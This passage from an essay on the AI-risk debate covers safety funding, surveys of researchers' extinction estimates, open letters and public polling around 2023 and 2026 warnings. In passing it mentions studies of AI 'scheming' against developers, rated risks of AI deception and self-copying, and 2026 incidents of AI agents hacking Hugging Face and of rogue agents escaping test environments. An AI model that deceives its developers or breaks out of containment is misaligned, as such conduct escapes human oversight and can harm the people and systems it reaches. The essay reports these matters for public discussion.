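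Transformer gives more specific reasons to worry. Joining the Alignment Forum, where much of the debate takes place, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish through normal academic channels, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, with the ape language research of the 1970s, when enthusiasts read too much into what chimpanzees did. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers.

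Pressure can also come from the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. On the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, where Ahmed was also a guest, the editors of a journal issue containing the study argued that a few wealthy industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If so, sceptics who work for those industrialists' companies depend on patronage at least as much as the people they criticise.

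Influence over a research agenda includes influence over what its terms mean. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares two American policy documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protecting people from discrimination by ordinary systems, while California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties. A system could be safe in either sense and unsafe in the other. When money for "AI safety" grows, a politician may believe it pays for both kinds of work, while most of it goes to the kind the donors meant.

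### The case for patrons

Defenders of the funders reply that somebody had to pay, because universities and governments would not. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". US federal agencies had little interest in alignment, and for nearly a decade a small group worked on it almost alone. If ordinary institutions won't fund work on a serious problem, a rich person who takes it seriously may be the only source of money. CIFAR similarly funded neural network research when few others would.

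The history is accurate but incomplete. Universities may have ignored alignment because they were complacent or because they found the arguments weak, and a patron's funding doesn't show which. The reply also explains how the concentration began better than it explains why it should continue. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students for it. If the field can attract ordinary academic support, it has less need for one donor to choose its problems.

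Speed is a better argument for continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. A private funder can pay for an urgent project while a government agency is still appointing reviewers. But grants made quickly get less scrutiny, and mistakes can do a lot of harm. One commenter on the Coefficient recruitment post thought that the 2017 grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", since the company later helped start the race that many safety researchers fear.

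Funders can also harm a cause by making it look partisan. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that funding for opposing camps had polarised the field, so that politicians either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

### Paying for critics

Some funders have offered money to people who might prove them wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk. His companies collapsed two months later, before the contest was finished.

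Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and paid $225,000 for six essays. Most of the winners argued that the danger was less likely or further away than the funder assumed. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction within about 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should be much higher than they were. Another winning essay put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, and a third put the chance of AI systems becoming deceptive by default below 1%.

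The judges evidently didn't reward only flattery. Any effect on the funder's actions is harder to find, since its spending on AI has risen steeply. It may have considered the objections and rejected them, or it may have concluded from new models that the danger was closer. But the whole prize fund was less than a thousandth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Someone who wins $50,000 for a sceptical essay still has to earn a living afterwards, while someone who agrees with the funder can spend a career on its problems. Guaranteeing a few sceptics' salaries for five years, whatever they concluded, would better test whether the funder wants opposition.

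Coefficient does give some critics more lasting support. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on the field's insularity and disclosed the funding in it. The article accuses the community of groupthink but treats the risk itself as serious, so the criticism comes from a fairly friendly source.

Open Philanthropy also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2023 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and trying to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.12%. The discussions showed that many sceptics also saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, and that much of their disagreement with the worried group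 was about how soon it might come.

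## Whether leading figures speak for AI researchers at large

Tens of thousands of people publish AI research, and few of them discuss extinction in public. Prominent figures on both sides of the debate often claim that the rest agree with them. Michael Jordan says that fear of extinction is uncommon among researchers, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Surveys can test both claims, although they can't show whether the majority is right.

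People with large audiences tend to take sides. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the arguments in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included LeCun. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and much less about values. Ordinary researchers are harder to sort into two camps.

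### The two largest surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

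| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high figures. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more. Hinton's 10 to 20% is therefore higher than most researchers' estimates but not an outlier.

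LeCun's view also has support among respondents. For another question, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. About 42% put the chance of extremely bad results, such as extinction, below 5%, and 68% thought good results more likely than bad ones. But 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results, which few of the podcast's guests would have done.

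The treaty proposal bases its claim of consensus partly on this survey's finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result. The other 62% saw a smaller chance. When the questions mentioned extinction or disempowerment directly, between 41 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so the field was at best about evenly split.

The other large survey gives a very different impression. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 wrote an answer. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers by hand in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk, fewer than named hype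 (5.1%) or alignment and control (4.0%).

The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. One respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, "is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed this under "safety", which had 1.6% of the answers. Other categories covered superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and with alignment and control, these come to 12% at most, since one answer could go into several categories. Even on this broadest count, only a small minority gave fears of this kind as their main worry, but that minority could be more than three times as large as the 3.4%.

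### Five per cent and three per cent

These results are compatible because one survey asked for a probability and the other for a single top worry. Suppose every researcher thought serious misuse of AI was 90% likely and extinction 5% likely, and worried most about misuse. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5% for extinction, and the UCL team would find that nobody named extinction as their top worry.

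The AI Impacts survey also found that researchers worry about ordinary harms. When asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other.

The form of a question can greatly change the result even within one survey. The UCL team also gave respondents a list of possible harms to tick, and 77% ticked misinformation, about nine times the share who named it in their own words (Tech Brew, 2025). Asking for only one worry leaves the others unrecorded, so the 3.4% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share of researchers who worry about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main person sorting the answers, answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not", but respondents had been asked a different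 question.

The two results are still a little hard to reconcile. Anyone who really believed that humanity had a 5% chance of dying out or losing control of its future might be expected to worry about that most. Perhaps researchers worry more about harms that are already happening, or that they feel able to prevent. Or perhaps many of them don't mean the 5% very seriously.

There is some evidence for the last explanation. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which college graduates, not AI researchers, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of its survey, objects that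 the effect has appeared only once, and that a researcher with a tiny number in mind would write 0 or 1%, not 5%.

That is a fair reply, but the AI Impacts figures have an inconsistency of their own. The median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, but only 5% for extinction from AI by any route, which includes loss of control. Respondents were assigned to the two questions at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made extinction seem more plausible. The survey is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the difference between its 5% and 10% figures means very little.

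### Who answered, and who was asked

Most of the researchers who received either survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which counts only the responses analysed. For its own survey, AI Impacts offered $50 and sent several reminders, and 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses responded.

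Even a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The true share of researchers who would give extinction a chance of 10% or more could be as low as 6 to 8%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have done so, or over 90%, if all of them would have. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the researchers who answered its survey were not unusually worried about AI. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk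 as respondents overall, 5%, so activists can't have produced that figure. Some bias surely remains. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme results, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also answered less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

The two teams disagree more deeply about what researchers are experts in. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated its respondents as forecasters with "privileged access to relevant knowledge". Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but argue that their guesses are among the best available and that policy has to rely on someone's guesses. Both teams have a point, but how well researchers forecast doesn't matter for the narrower question of what they believe.

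It matters which researchers a survey includes. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had been invited to take part but hadn't replied, and suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or keener to be heard. The UCL team surveyed researchers who had recently posted papers in four AI categories on a preprint site, including scientists who only use AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so neither survey is a good guide to opinion inside the leading laboratories.

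Some people from those laboratories are much more worried. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several estimates besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5% over a century. Laboratory staff may be more alarmed because they see unreleased models, or because people who were already alarmed took those jobs. The staff estimates also come only from people who chose to share them.

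Other samples show how much the answer can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. The research group Epoch AI examined forecasters it describes as mostly junior AI professionals, with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad results a chance of more than 10%. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on research-related tests in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take their near-term forecasts seriously, but predicting a test score a year ahead is a very different task from predicting the end of humanity.

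### Newer evidence

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun has argued this for years, and on this point he seems to speak for a majority, or did at the time. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard. The largest group (41%) expected both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive and 10% were sceptical.

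*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Panellists don't know which comments came from a famous person, so the method by design removes the effect of authority, which ordinary debate cannot do.

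The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, designing weapons or copying itself. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. These included unemployment and inequality as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so the panel's concerns span both research communities.

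The numbers look more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but they are for a much smaller disaster. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so an economic shock could qualify without killing anyone. People willing to rate two dozen risks three times are probably also more interested in the subject than the average researcher.

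All this evidence predates the incidents of summer 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ. Anyone who claims to know what most AI researchers think now is extrapolating from answers researchers gave about much weaker systems.

### Are the unworried uninformed?

Leading figures who warn about extinction sometimes suggest that their colleagues would agree if they knew the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering how well they knew various ideas, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

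The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't fully check, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found that opinions formed two clusters, in which people saw AI either as a tool under human control or as an agent that might escape it.

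Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. If so, researchers who dismiss the risk are rejecting a version of it they know from films, and would worry more if they read the technical work. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to seek out the literature and learn its vocabulary.

Field's results don't show which of these readings is right, and the relationship is weak in any case. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who were about 9% of the sample and mostly came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field attended. They knew the terms and were very worried, which would produce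 a correlation even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

In an experiment, Field had participants read one of four passages chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI professor Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. However, only 87 people got that far in the survey, and people learn little from a few minutes of reading. It would be better to survey students before and after a full course on AI safety, including some who took it only because it was compulsory.

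The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning methods. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's argument and say that they would worry less if they understood how the systems work, but that inference would be no better than Field's. Most participants were neither complacent nor panicked: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

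### Counting signatures

Most people have never heard of these surveys, but many have seen headlines about hundreds of experts signing a warning. The warning, a single sentence published in May 2023 by Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) puts the number of signatories at over 350. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

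Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private. If researchers keep quiet because each thinks the others would laugh, 350 signatures show them that they are mistaken. But the list can't show how common the view is, because it doesn't count people who disagree. It had 350 signers, many of whom weren't AI researchers, whereas AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from a single year of papers at its six conferences and journals.

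People who sign the same sentence don't necessarily share the same belief. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, and was then surprised by headlines saying that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he had taken the sentence to mean that the risk deserved serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do, and that he didn't think AI threatened extinction. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted early signatories of another letter from 2023, which had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and found that relatively few were mainly worried about the end of humanity.

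In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published another statement, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement had more than 800 signatories at first and later more than 100,000.

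These signatories also had different concerns. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. The group's variety is politically impressive because people who agree on little else want the same policy. But 100,000 signatures from the public add nothing to the first few hundred as evidence of what scientists believe. The statement also makes the ban depend on a scientific consensus without specifying who could determine whether one exists.

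In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

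Pinker has long argued that fears of AI destroying humanity are misguided, so his signature can hardly mean that he shares them. Someone can sign because they think Anthropic is dangerous or hypocritical, or because they dislike its warnings' influence on the law. The statement is therefore weak evidence of agreement about AI risk. It does show that Anthropic, one of the most prominent sources of warnings about AI, can't count on the support of others who give them.

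On all three lists, some people may also have signed because they could see who already had. An anonymous survey avoids most of this influence, so its less dramatic results are more informative.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried a more careful way of finding out what experts agree on. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, they commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that the first had 96 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The advisers commented on drafts, but the writers made the final decisions on content.

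The contributors used preprints and company reports as well as peer-reviewed research, since much of the work on AI appears first in those forms. They chose sources for originality, influence, and how openly the authors described their methods, limitations and opposing views. This keeps the report up to date but gives the people choosing a lot of power. Influence partly measures how well known the authors already are.

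The report records that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It doesn't take the side of those who warn, although a sceptic might expect it to, given Bengio's own views. It presents the range of views honestly, but readers can't tell from it whether the three groups are similar in size or whether one consists of a few people.

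Saeri and colleagues, who cite the report as a catalogue of threats, complain that few attempts have been made to rank AI risks systematically, and their Delphi study was meant to help fill that gap. The report covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out many narrower systems that AI ethics researchers study, such as software for detecting benefit fraud. It also avoids recommending policies. Bommasani, a contributor, calls it the best summary of the evidence available, but points out that it can only report agreement that already exists. It has no procedure for helping experts resolve disagreements, and he thinks adding one would overburden a process that already takes more than a hundred people many months.

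### A consensus at NeurIPS?

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take on the job of finding consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts that builds up from rigorous evidence. NeurIPS is the largest AI conference, and over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The process must include the right people and be free from outside pressure, and he argues that no other gathering brings together so many kinds of AI researcher or has such a strong reputation.

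His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and a committee picks authors from a mix of disciplines, institutions and countries. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and the published reports include comments from dissenters. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

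Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start small by setting up a permanent working group, inviting papers that compare conflicting evidence, or holding a debate and surveying attendees before and after. His example topics are technical. They include which tests of AI models are reliable enough for laws to refer to, and whether the law should single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, as an American executive order did with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

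Bommasani expects many researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. He replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy, that its scope has always expanded, and that questions about tests and thresholds depend mainly on technical knowledge. Others will say that AI researchers are too divided, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others see it as a normal technology. He answers that climate scientists were also bitterly divided at first. People who disagree about which risks come first can still agree on better ways to measure them, or on which evidence would reduce their uncertainty.

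The conference also depends on AI companies for much of its funding, and their staff attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do in peer review. That seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, but a finding about which models the law should cover would affect the employers of many of the people at the conference.

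Bommasani's replies are more convincing for tests and thresholds than for extinction, where researchers have nothing like the decades of temperature records that climate scientists could argue over. He also mentions a criticism of the IPCC, that a group seeking agreement tends to settle on the middle of the range and play down extreme possibilities. This criticism would apply more strongly to AI, because extreme possibilities are what AI experts disagree about most. A NeurIPS consensus might therefore leave out Hinton's main concern because it is contested, and readers could mistake the omission for reassurance.

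The survey before and after a debate would be worth doing even if no consensus followed. The organisers could ask a random sample of attendees for both a probability and their main worry, and follow up with those who don't reply. Repeating the survey every year would show whether researchers' opinions shift after new evidence or after a famous colleague's announcement. Existing surveys are too infrequent to separate the two.

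## What public warnings and reassurances change

Pollsters survey the public far more often than anyone surveys AI researchers, so a famous warning's effect should be easier to detect in public opinion than among researchers. Two episodes allow a rough test. In May 2023 Hinton, one of the best-known people in his field, left Google and began warning about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who was almost unknown outside the laboratories, resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning, and his senior colleague Evan Hubinger backed him. If eminence is what persuades people, Hinton's warning should have had the greater effect.

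### After Hinton left Google

The *New York Times* first reported Hinton's departure on 1 May 2023. His fellow laureates soon took opposite sides in public. Bengio told the BBC at the end of May that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and LeCun told the BBC in June that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

Four weeks before Hinton's announcement, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Over the following months, the public heard from Hinton, hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain. On 20 November, after these events, YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults, and 43% were very or somewhat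 concerned.

The three-point fall may not be real, since sampling error alone is at least 2.3 points either way. But the two polls make a large rise very unlikely. The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. LeCun's admirers could credit him with that increase, though by November people had also been using ChatGPT for a year without disaster.

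These polls could have missed a temporary rise in worry that began in May and faded by November. The April poll was also an imperfect baseline, because it came just after the release of GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause. In *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that asking people how concerned they are probably biases their answers. That is a good reason to distrust the 46% as a measure of how many Americans are worried, but it matters less for the change between the polls, since both used the same wording.

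### Eight days in September 2026

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He posted his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the safety work fake.

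Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc dates this reply to the following day, but the posting times encoded in the two posts' X identification numbers are only about 83 minutes apart.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News. The Next Web's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the main post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. One person who scrolls past a post three times may count as three views, but few other statements about AI risk are likely to have spread as widely.

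Better-known researchers then joined in. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity and 1% would be silly, but said that nobody knows how to work out a proper figure. He now thought such a catastrophe might be ten years away or less.

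Bengio and Hinton signed the October letter on containment standards. LeCun was unmoved and blamed the rogue agents on insecure test environments. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun also called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded".

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He worried about losing to China, which he thought the United States led by about a year (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). Three days later, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). On 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed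 was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

### What Hubinger's name added

The public had mostly ignored earlier dire warnings from researchers who resigned from AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), the difference this time was that two current Anthropic employees confirmed some of what Coxon said. One was Hubinger, and the other was presumably Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios likewise wrote that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger supported it.

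Hubinger was hardly more famous than Coxon outside the field, so most of the people who saw his post can't have been deferring to his reputation. His job mattered more. Readers could suspect Coxon, a departing employee, of exaggerating what people inside the laboratories believe. Hubinger led Anthropic's alignment research, so he was in a position to know, and he had reasons to deny Coxon's claim if he could. His reply was therefore good evidence for the claim. It was much weaker evidence about extinction, because the two men had worked at the same company and heard the same arguments.

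Hubinger also gave a probability, which Coxon's post had not done, and "more than 10%" was easy to repeat. 凤凰网 even attributed the figure to Coxon and described him as one of Anthropic's top safety researchers, though he was unknown and Hubinger was his senior colleague.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives Hubinger's standing little role in his explanation of the episode. He argues that people had been raising alarms for years with little effect, and that the public became more receptive in 2026. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, AI had produced striking results in mathematics, and more people outside the industry had begun to think they should pay attention. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out on the same day. Lambert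 considers this opportunistic media work, not a conspiracy, and doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

Lambert's account fits the comparison with 2023 better than an explanation based on eminence. Hinton, a Nobel laureate far better known than Hubinger, had been giving similar odds for three years, and on *Newsnight* he was commenting on a warning that a 27-year-old had started. But Lambert's explanation leaves room for Hubinger's influence, since even a receptive public needs someone to start a warning and someone to keep it spreading. X could test this with data it already has. If views of Coxon's post were already climbing steeply in the first 83 minutes, Hubinger's reply did not launch it. If they took off only afterwards, his seniority probably mattered a great deal.

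### Polls before and after

By one measure, American liberals have become much more worried since 2023 while conservatives have not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose by 19 points in three years. These are the comparisons that repeat a question:

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later |
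|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned AI will end humanity, all adults | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) |
| YouGov: the same concern, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: the same concern, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | "little changed" (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

YouGov's summary dates the later figures for liberals and conservatives only as "today", so they don't show whether liberals became more worried before or after 8 September. Other polls suggest that unease about AI, at least, was growing before then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed Americans from 22 to 28 June, more than two months before Coxon resigned, and found them increasingly worried about AI in daily life and about losing jobs to it.

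The split between liberals and conservatives counts against the view that Hinton's authority changed the public's mind, since both groups could hear his warnings. Liberals may trust scientists more, in which case he may have persuaded only the people inclined to listen. Or liberals may have turned against AI because Trump and some of the richest men in America were promoting it, and would have done so even if Hinton had stayed at Google. After Trump's "hoax" posts, a poll of 18 to 21 September found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Conservatives' worry about extinction did not fall between 2023 and 2026, so Trump can at most have stopped it from rising as liberals' did.

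The highest figure, 73%, came on 30 September in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

This figure doesn't show that worry has soared since YouGov's 43% in 2023, because the two polls asked different questions. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival is a much lower bar than something that "will cause" the end of the human race, and many people could worry about one and not the other. Wording makes a large difference even when the subject stays the same. In a separate YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" without naming one, 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race. In mid-September, Common Dreams'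 *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) publicised another figure. None of these polls can be treated as an earlier or later round of another.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is more useful because the pollster had also asked it in March. The attack on Hugging Face, the resignation, Hinton's television appearance and the president's posts all came between the two polls, yet the share who expected AI to do more harm than good was "little changed" at 53%. This suggests that the most widely seen AI warning ever made little difference to how Americans expected AI to affect their own lives, though it doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction.

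People may also believe a warning and change little else. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI off their list. People may feel there is nothing they can do, or they may say "likely" to a pollster without quite meaning it. Someone in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion noticed the same pattern with climate change. More than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but support for Europe's green parties had not surged.

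A better poll would be simple to run. YouGov could repeat its 2023 question every month, unchanged, with a sample large enough to detect a shift of two or three points. It would then be possible to compare public opinion before and after the next resignation or reassurance.

### Experiments on persuasion

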